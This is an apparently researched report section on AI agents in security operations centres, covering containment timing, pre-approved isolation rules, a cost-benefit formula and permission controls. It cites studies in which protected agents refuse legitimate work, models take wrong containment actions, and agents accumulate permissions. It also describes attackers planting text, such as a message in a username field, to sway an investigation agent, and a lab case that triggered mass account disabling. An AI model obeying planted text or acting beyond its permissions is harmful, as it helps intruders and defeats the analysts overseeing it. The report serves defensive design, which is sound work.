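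Attackers also get through the early stages quickly without agents of their own. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports that, in 27 cases studied by the security company Elastic, attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infecting a computer. The sample is small, but at that speed the intruder in the FIN-112 example could be inside m.osei's mailbox before an analyst had opened the alert.

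### Where the defender's time goes

Defenders rarely publish times for each stage of a response, but the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run non-profit, did so after AI agents attacked it in September 2026. According to Columbus, DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine hours to contain the attack. Its volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a staffed SOC should respond much faster. Detection took about 1% of the total time, and people spent the rest planning and carrying out the response.

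Measured times are harder to find for a policy check, a credential issuer or an analyst's approval of a containment action. The closest measurement of the handover between agents comes from Kim and colleagues, whose protected agent took about 3.5 seconds longer per task than an ordinary one. The times below are therefore assumptions, chosen to show how the parts compare in the FIN-112 incident.

| Stage | Who or what does it | Assumed time |
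|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Investigation agent, with several log searches | 3 minutes |
| Findings and proposal | Code checks the fields, and the response agent writes a proposal | 15 seconds |
| Policy check | Ordinary code | 1 second |
| Credential issue | Ordinary code | 1 second |
| Human approval | Analyst | 5 minutes by day, 45 minutes at night |
| Execution | Playbook and endpoint agent | 30 seconds |

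Without approval, containment takes 3 minutes and 47 seconds. A single agent with administrator credentials would save 17 seconds by skipping the handover, the policy check and the credential issuer. With approval, containment takes nearly nine minutes by day and nearly 49 minutes at night, and the night figure is well past CrowdStrike's average breakout time. An attacker's agent that issues 1,500 commands an hour could run about seven commands in those 17 seconds, and more than 1,100 while the night analyst's approval is pending.

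The night figure matters more than the day figure because, in Sophos's cases, attackers deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Over a longer period, 37% of the attacks that Sophos could time began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m.

Even the single agent would be too slow to stop a 27-second breakout, because its investigation alone takes three minutes. To stop the fastest intruders, a SOC has to act before any language model finishes investigating.

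### Containment authorised in advance

A SOC can give its approval before the incident, by approving a rule instead of an individual action. In the example it might work like this:

1. The head of the SOC and the head of finance agree that the SOC may isolate any finance workstation when one particular detection rule fires. They record the rule, the action, the group of machines and a limit on how many the SOC may isolate per hour.
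2. The rule sees the unfamiliar sign-in followed by copying to an outside address, and opens incident 2041 with FIN-112 in it.
3. Ordinary code fills in the proposal. The policy check finds the standing approval, and the issuer creates the usual credential for one action on one host.
4. The playbook isolates FIN-112, about half a minute after the alert.
5. The investigation agent then reads the records and reports to an analyst, who decides whether to release the machine.

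The message in the username field cannot prevent the isolation, because no model reads it before step 5. It could still mislead the analyst into releasing FIN-112, but by then the copying has stopped and the analyst has time to phone the accountant.

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption is the best-documented product that contains attacks without approval for each action. According to Microsoft, it combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into one incident, then identifies the assets that the attacker controls and contains them. It can block other computers from communicating with a device, isolate the device itself, or disable an account. It can also restrict what an account does on protected computers without disabling it in the directory.

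Microsoft's detection uses a mix of machine-learning methods, including neural networks and small language models, and isn't fully deterministic. Microsoft doesn't specify which of these methods process text that an attacker could write, so a SOC shouldn't assume that this product provides the protection of the five steps above.

Microsoft's published figures also differ. Its documentation gives a confidence of 99% or higher for containment, meaning the share of detections that are correct in real customer data. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually. A Microsoft marketing page claims "above 99.99% confidence" and says the company disrupts 35,000 incidents a month. If each percentage applied to whole incidents, 99% would allow up to 350 mistakes a month and 99.99% only three or four.

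The marketing page also reports that disruption stops ransomware in three minutes on average, and that Microsoft contained 120,000 accounts and saved 180,000 devices in six months. In an attack in early 2024, Microsoft's product protected more than 99% of a company's user devices in the second wave, while the attacker encrypted every server that ran another vendor's product. Microsoft doesn't explain how it arrived at these figures. The page also claims that customers' likelihood of being encrypted fell by 300%, which is impossible. The three-minute average is still plausible for software that doesn't wait for a person.

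Customers have limited control over when automatic attack disruption acts. Only a Security Administrator or someone with a higher role can set exclusions, and Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against them. Excluding a group of devices also switches off other automated responses for that group. To turn the whole feature off, a customer has to open a support case. Setting a device group to "Semi" requires approval for some clean-up actions, but according to Microsoft, attack disruption can still act there without approval.

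Reversing an action is simpler. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that an analyst can release a device or re-enable an account from the incident page, or choose "Undo" in the list of past actions. Other software can also reverse an action by accident. Microsoft warns that a script that regularly checks whether all employees have working accounts could re-enable an intruder's account during the attack.

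The feature doesn't use credentials limited to one incident. By default, it disables Active Directory accounts by acting as LocalSystem, a highly privileged built-in account, on the domain controller. It relies on Microsoft's detectors and its choice of targets to avoid disabling the wrong accounts.

### When is it worth acting without waiting?

A SOC can compare the expected gain from acting at once with the expected cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, L the loss that the company averts by acting now, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. The SOC should act at once if

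p × L > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the loss averted times the probability of an attack, and the right side is the cost of disruption times the probability of no attack. Equivalently, acting is justified when p > C / (L + C).

Suppose the alert has a 60% chance of being real and acting now would avert a loss of $50,000:

| Action | C | p × L | (1 − p) × C | Decision | Lowest p that justifies acting |
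|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a workstation | $2,000 | $30,000 | $800 | Act | 3.8% |
| Isolate a domain controller | $500,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 | Wait for an analyst | 90.9% |

The difference comes entirely from C. Isolating the domain controller stops everybody from signing in, so the SOC needs to be nearly certain.

L is only the part of the attack's loss that comes from waiting. It may be small if an analyst answers in five minutes, but it is larger at night. The cost of a wrong isolation also falls at night if the accountant is asleep. The SOC could therefore isolate FIN-112 automatically at 2 a.m. but ask an analyst first at 2 p.m. L also depends on the target. An intruder who controls a domain controller can do far more than $50,000 of damage. If L were $5 million, the left side would be $3 million and the SOC should isolate the server at once. Nobody knows L precisely, so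 a SOC should try several values before relying on the result.

Sometimes it can lower C instead. Petri reports that Microsoft's containment for critical assets is meant to keep them running even when they are compromised. If a mistaken partial containment of this kind cost $20,000, the right side would fall to $8,000 and the action would pass.

The rule is least reliable when p is low. At p = 3.8%, the SOC would isolate 25 clean workstations for every compromised one, and employees would soon demand an end to the practice. The formula treats each mistake separately, but the twentieth wrong isolation in a week does more harm than the first. The hourly limit in the standing approval helps reduce this harm.

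### When an attacker can change p

The rule assumes that p is an accurate estimate. Suppose the investigation agent reports that the domain controller is compromised, and 95% of such verdicts have been right in the past. The left side of the rule is $47,500 and the right side is $25,000, so the SOC isolates the server.

Suppose intruders cause 5 in every 100 of these verdicts by planting text, and the agent is still right in 95% of the others. The real value of p drops to 90.25%. The left side is $45,125 and the right side is $48,750, so isolating the server loses money on average. Isolating a workstation remains worthwhile even if intruders cause 95 in every 100 verdicts.

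The average doesn't reflect the worst case, because the intruder chooses when to attack. If an intruder induced the verdict that the SOC is reviewing, p is close to zero, however accurate the agent has been. The intruder can also raise C by attacking on payday. Microsoft's 99% precision has the same weakness. With p = 0.99, the rule would approve isolating the domain controller, at $49,500 against $5,000. But Microsoft measured that precision on real customer data, where presumably few attackers were trying to trigger containment. Enriquez did trigger it in his laboratory, where he got Defender to disable every account.

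An intruder can also push p down. If the message in the username field leads the investigation agent to estimate only a 2% chance that FIN-112 is compromised, the left side falls to $1,000 and the right side rises to $1,960, so the SOC leaves the intruder connected. The detection rule alone justified 60%, so for cheap actions the code should use the rule's figure whenever the model's is lower.

The SOC should distrust a high confidence score from the model when the action is high-impact. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, in Help Net Security, describes guidance from AWS and SANS staff on securing AI agents. Under that guidance, high-impact actions go to a person whatever the confidence score, while low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended. The guidance covers companies' agents in general, but the reasoning applies well to a SOC. A person's approval is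 worth the delay when C is high and an attacker can influence p.

### Would a fully autonomous agent do better?

Supporters of full autonomy can point to attacks that no rule anticipated. A standing approval doesn't help if no detection fires, and an attacker's agent that changes tactics within 29 seconds may find a method the rules miss. A language model that can act on its own judgment might recognise the new method and cut the intruder off at 3 a.m., while the separated design would have to wait for a person to approve the response.

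However, a separated design can also run without approval. The investigation agent can report a compromised workstation that no rule caught, and the response side can isolate it within the incident scope in under four minutes. A single agent would be only 17 seconds faster on that machine, which is too small a gain to justify giving it administrator credentials. Acting sooner also does not necessarily mean acting correctly. GPT-5.2 contained earliest in Barnes's simulated intrusions, but it also took wrong actions in the largest share of them.

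Full autonomy has a stronger advantage when an intrusion spreads. If the intruder moves from FIN-112 to FIN-118, a single agent could isolate the second machine as soon as it noticed. In the separated design, the SOC first has to add FIN-118 to the incident record. Code can do this in seconds if the intruder triggers the same rule there. If the intruder triggers no rule, containment has to wait for an analyst to respond, as it does on every protected server.

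A company can shorten that wait by having somebody on duty at night, either its own analyst or an outside provider's. Sophos found that intruders stayed a median of two days at customers it was already monitoring, compared with five days where it was called in to respond. Sophos sells the monitoring, and companies that pay for it may be better defended in other ways, so the service probably explains only part of the difference.

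## What else does the separation cost in daily work?

The separation adds delay. The policy check also refuses some legitimate actions, somebody has to keep its lists and records current, and the response side works with less information than the investigator had. These problems tempt people to loosen the limits, either by giving the investigation agent more permissions or by making emergency access routine.

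### Refused legitimate work

The best measurements of refused work come from office assistants. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that, in earlier studies, defences based on fixed rules reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider that comparison unfair because the protected agents got no human help, while the unprotected agents would, in real products, keep asking a person for approval.

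Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents, each stricter or better informed than the one before:

- The basic agent asks a person before every action with consequences.
- The tracking agent keeps track of which data came from untrusted sources, and asks only when an action would break a rule.
- FIDES also hides untrusted text behind labels, as in Willison's dual-model pattern.
- Prudentia, their own design, also tells the model the rules, so that it can look for a plan that breaks none of them.

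| Agent | o3-mini, no approvals | o3-mini, unlimited approvals | GPT-5, no approvals | GPT-5, unlimited approvals | GPT-5, approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 62.5% | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Tracking | 35.5% | 62.5% | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The percentages show the share of tasks completed, and the last column gives the average number of approvals across all successful tasks in one run. With o3-mini, FIDES working alone completed 12.4 points fewer tasks than the basic agent with unlimited approvals. Prudentia reduced that gap to 3.4 points, and with GPT-5 it completed no fewer tasks than the basic agent. GPT-4o, an older model, did worse under Prudentia than under FIDES when neither could ask for approval (42.5% against 50.3%), so the gain depends on a model that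 plans well. Prudentia also raised GPT-4o's cost per task from about one cent or less to between four and six cents, and roughly doubled the number of steps o3-mini needed.

Part of Prudentia's gain comes from asking the user better questions. If an email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. A SOC would have to adapt this, because an analyst who vouched for the FIN-112 logs would also be vouching for the message in the username field. The analyst could instead confirm the list of hosts and accounts in the incident record, so that the response side could act on any of them.

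The percentages probably don't carry over to a SOC. AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, travel, messages and office work, and users often say what they want done and to whom. In containment, the target nearly always comes from telemetry, and tasks of that kind needed the most approvals. Kolluri and colleagues also assumed that people would approve the right actions. An unfinished containment does more harm than an unfinished travel booking, because the intruder stays connected. Telling the response agent which actions and targets the policy check will accept still takes little effort to try. It may not help every model, since Claude's plans in SOCpilot broke the rules more often when the prompt contained those rules.

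Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured refusals more directly by training a small model to predict which permissions each office task needed and testing it on 100 tasks from an invented company. The model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep this rate below 10% while granting few unnecessary permissions, and neither model met both conditions. A separate set of rules banned risky combinations of permissions. Used without Noyan's model, these rules blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments and removed only 11.5% to 13.6% of those departments' risk-weighted permissions.

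A SOC can avoid some of these errors by taking permissions from the incident record instead of predicting them. It should still measure what it refuses. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), evaluations of least privilege should count false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. The useful figure is

false refusal rate = legitimate proposals refused ÷ all legitimate proposals

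Suppose the policy check refuses 29 of 200 proposals in a month, and analysts find that 20 of those refused were bad and nine were legitimate. The raw refusal rate is 14.5%, but the false refusal rate is 5%, or nine of the 180 legitimate proposals. The raw refusal rate would rise during an attack if the check correctly refused more bad proposals.

### Keeping the lists and records current

The design relies on an action allowlist, a list of protected assets, a role for each playbook and an inventory that gives every host a number. All of these go out of date. Suppose the company replaces its 4,000 hosts every four years, or about four each working day. If a new machine takes five working days to appear in the inventory, about 20 are missing at any time. Automated containment can't be used against an intruder on one of them, because a proposal needs the host's inventory number.

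Many SOCs would have to change how they work before they could maintain these lists. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which drew on 444 practitioners, found that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that 38% used vendors' tools without customising them. Incident-scoped credentials need customisation because the main products' documented permission models don't include them.

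Existing tools also connect badly. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One security engineer told them that many customers had bought products that work poorly together, and that some were badly configured or never deployed.

Some connections offer only broad permissions, and others offer narrow ones that take effort to use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store code. An older type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. GitHub offers a narrower token that would cover this task, but the next task may need a different one. In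 a SOC, somebody has to work out the narrowest setting for each console and repeat the work when the vendor changes its permissions.

Add-ons bring the same problem. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 third-party skills, which are packages that teach an agent new tasks, and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of them, almost one in ten.

Nobody appears to have measured how many hours a SOC spends on this upkeep. The policy check can provide a partial measure if it records a reason for each refusal, such as "host not in inventory" or "action not on the list". The SOC should collect these counts automatically, because busy analysts are likely to drop another manual report. In SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025), 69% of SOCs still relied on manual or mostly manual processes to report their metrics.

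### Acting on less information

Typed findings omit anything that has no field, and Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent lost most of its usefulness this way. A response agent that needs more information can ask again or act on what it has. Asking is safe if the questions come from a fixed list, such as whether a host is running a scheduled job, and code looks up the answers in the company's own records. If the investigator answers in free text, attacker-written text can reach the response agent again.

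Some of the missing information isn't in any record. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an investigation agent in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts for about 14 months. The agent could use only a fixed set of read-only tools. Six other analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

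The analysts kept some or all of the agent's text in 98 of their reports. On 34 tickets, however, they deleted the action it recommended without replacing it. In two of those cases, somebody had already taken the action. The agent called 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which can make a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students at the university often set these up, but the agent had no tool that provided this information. On 12 tickets, analysts had to fill in details about the device, the user or the traffic by hand.

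These figures suggest that automatic action on the agent's recommendations would have been unwelcome in nearly a third of the tickets. A response agent reading only typed findings would have had even less information than this investigator. The figures aren't error rates, because nobody independently checked who was right, the analysts picked their own tickets, and the researchers had built the agent.

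The same study suggests that people need more than typed fields. Analysts used the agent on only three tickets in its first four weeks, when it reported its searches as text. They began to use it regularly after the researchers added screenshots of the original sources. A SOC can send the response agent the typed findings and show the analyst the evidence behind them.

A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. In the example company, BKP-01 would cause the same false alarm every night. Ordinary code could prevent this by adding the backup schedule to the findings.

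Elastic, which sells security software, has published an account of similar errors in its own SOC. Its agents gave the right verdict about 60% of the time and added a long summary to every case. Analysts found that reading a wrong summary took longer than sorting the alert themselves, and stopped reading the summaries. With the same model, accuracy rose to 92% after Elastic gave the agents instructions written for each detection rule, details about the employee involved, and analysts' reasons for closing similar cases in the past 30 days.

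Elastic is describing its own product here and doesn't give the number of alerts. The company counts a verdict as correct if it matches the analyst's reason for closing the case. It has since added a button that closes a case as "AI Correct", which makes agreement the quickest choice and may inflate the later figure. Even at 92%, the agents would get 80 verdicts wrong in every 1,000 alerts. These errors can happen without prompt injection, so a SOC that never expects such an attack still has a reason to limit the actions a verdict can trigger.

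The improvement also required the agents to read more, including staff records. Patel's example of an analyst agent that searched payroll data shows the risk. A SOC can reduce it by having code fetch a few fields, such as whether the employee is about to leave, instead of giving the agent access to the whole staff database. Elastic retrieves this information with ordinary queries to save time and money, but doing so also limits what the agent can read.

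### Permission creep

Permission creep is the gradual build-up of permissions that nobody would have granted all at once. Suppose the company starts with a read-only investigator:

1. In January, analysts tire of closing duplicate alerts and let the agent close them.
2. In March, it needs to capture memory from servers, and the easiest permission to grant also allows it to run commands.
3. In June, the night shift is short of staff, so the agent gets temporary permission to isolate workstations. Nobody removes it.

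Each request solved a real problem, but by summer the company has rebuilt the single agent from the first example. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. Unused permissions tend to survive because removing them brings no visible benefit. People also grant requests too easily. Parkinson and colleagues cite another vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Neither figure comes from a SOC. A manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues similarly predicted that people reviewing a model's work would skip the check once because the tool usually works, and then "again and again".

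Parkinson and colleagues propose that extra permissions should expire and become more expensive as an agent accumulates them. The agent holds a small baseline and draws on a budget for anything more. In their example weights, reading costs 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The system multiplies these by

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is how close the agent has come to a forbidden combination. If the combination is Meta's three properties from the Rule of Two, an agent with one of them has φ = 1/3 and pays 1.5 times the basic price. With two it pays three times the price, and no budget can buy the third. The properties also stay with the session after a permission expires, because the agent still remembers what it read.

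This last rule would stop the creep in the example. Once an investigator has read attacker-written logs and confidential records, it can't gain write access in that session, even if a tired analyst would approve it. Parkinson and colleagues describe the scheme as a research proposal and haven't yet shown how well it works.

A SOC can measure permission creep by comparing the permissions an agent holds with those it has used in the past 90 days. If the investigator holds 20 and has used six, 70% are unused and somebody should justify or remove them. This percentage doesn't include added permissions that the agent does use, such as one for closing alerts every day. The SOC should therefore also count the investigator's write permissions and compare them with the list it originally approved. Each addition should have a named owner and an expiry date.

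### Emergency access

Sometimes the safeguards delay an urgent response. The credential issuer may fail, or ransomware may reach machines faster than analysts can add them to the incident record. The SOC then needs emergency access, which lets a person use the broad administrator credential without the normal checks.

Easy emergency access removes the protection when people are under the most pressure. If an analyst can tick a box that gives the response agent administrator rights for the night, the intruder's message can get BKP-01 isolated again. An intruder can also create the emergency, for example by triggering so many alerts that the analysts give up on individual approvals.

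The company should give emergency access only to people, never to an agent. Opening it could require two people, or one person and an immediate alert to the head of the SOC if the night shift has only one analyst. The credential should expire after an hour, and somebody who didn't use it should review the actions the next day. A budget like the one Parkinson and colleagues propose isn't a substitute for emergency access because, like a rate limit, it could run out during a fast-spreading intrusion.

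No SOC appears to have published how often it grants emergency access that bypasses its agents. A SOC can count its own grants per month, but it should also add up their hours. Ten one-hour grants leave the broad credential available for 10 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, while ten 12-hour grants leave it available for 120. If most grants happen because the same playbook is missing, the SOC should add it. A month with no grants may mean that the limits suit the work, or that analysts are using an old administrator password instead. The directory's sign-in records can show which.
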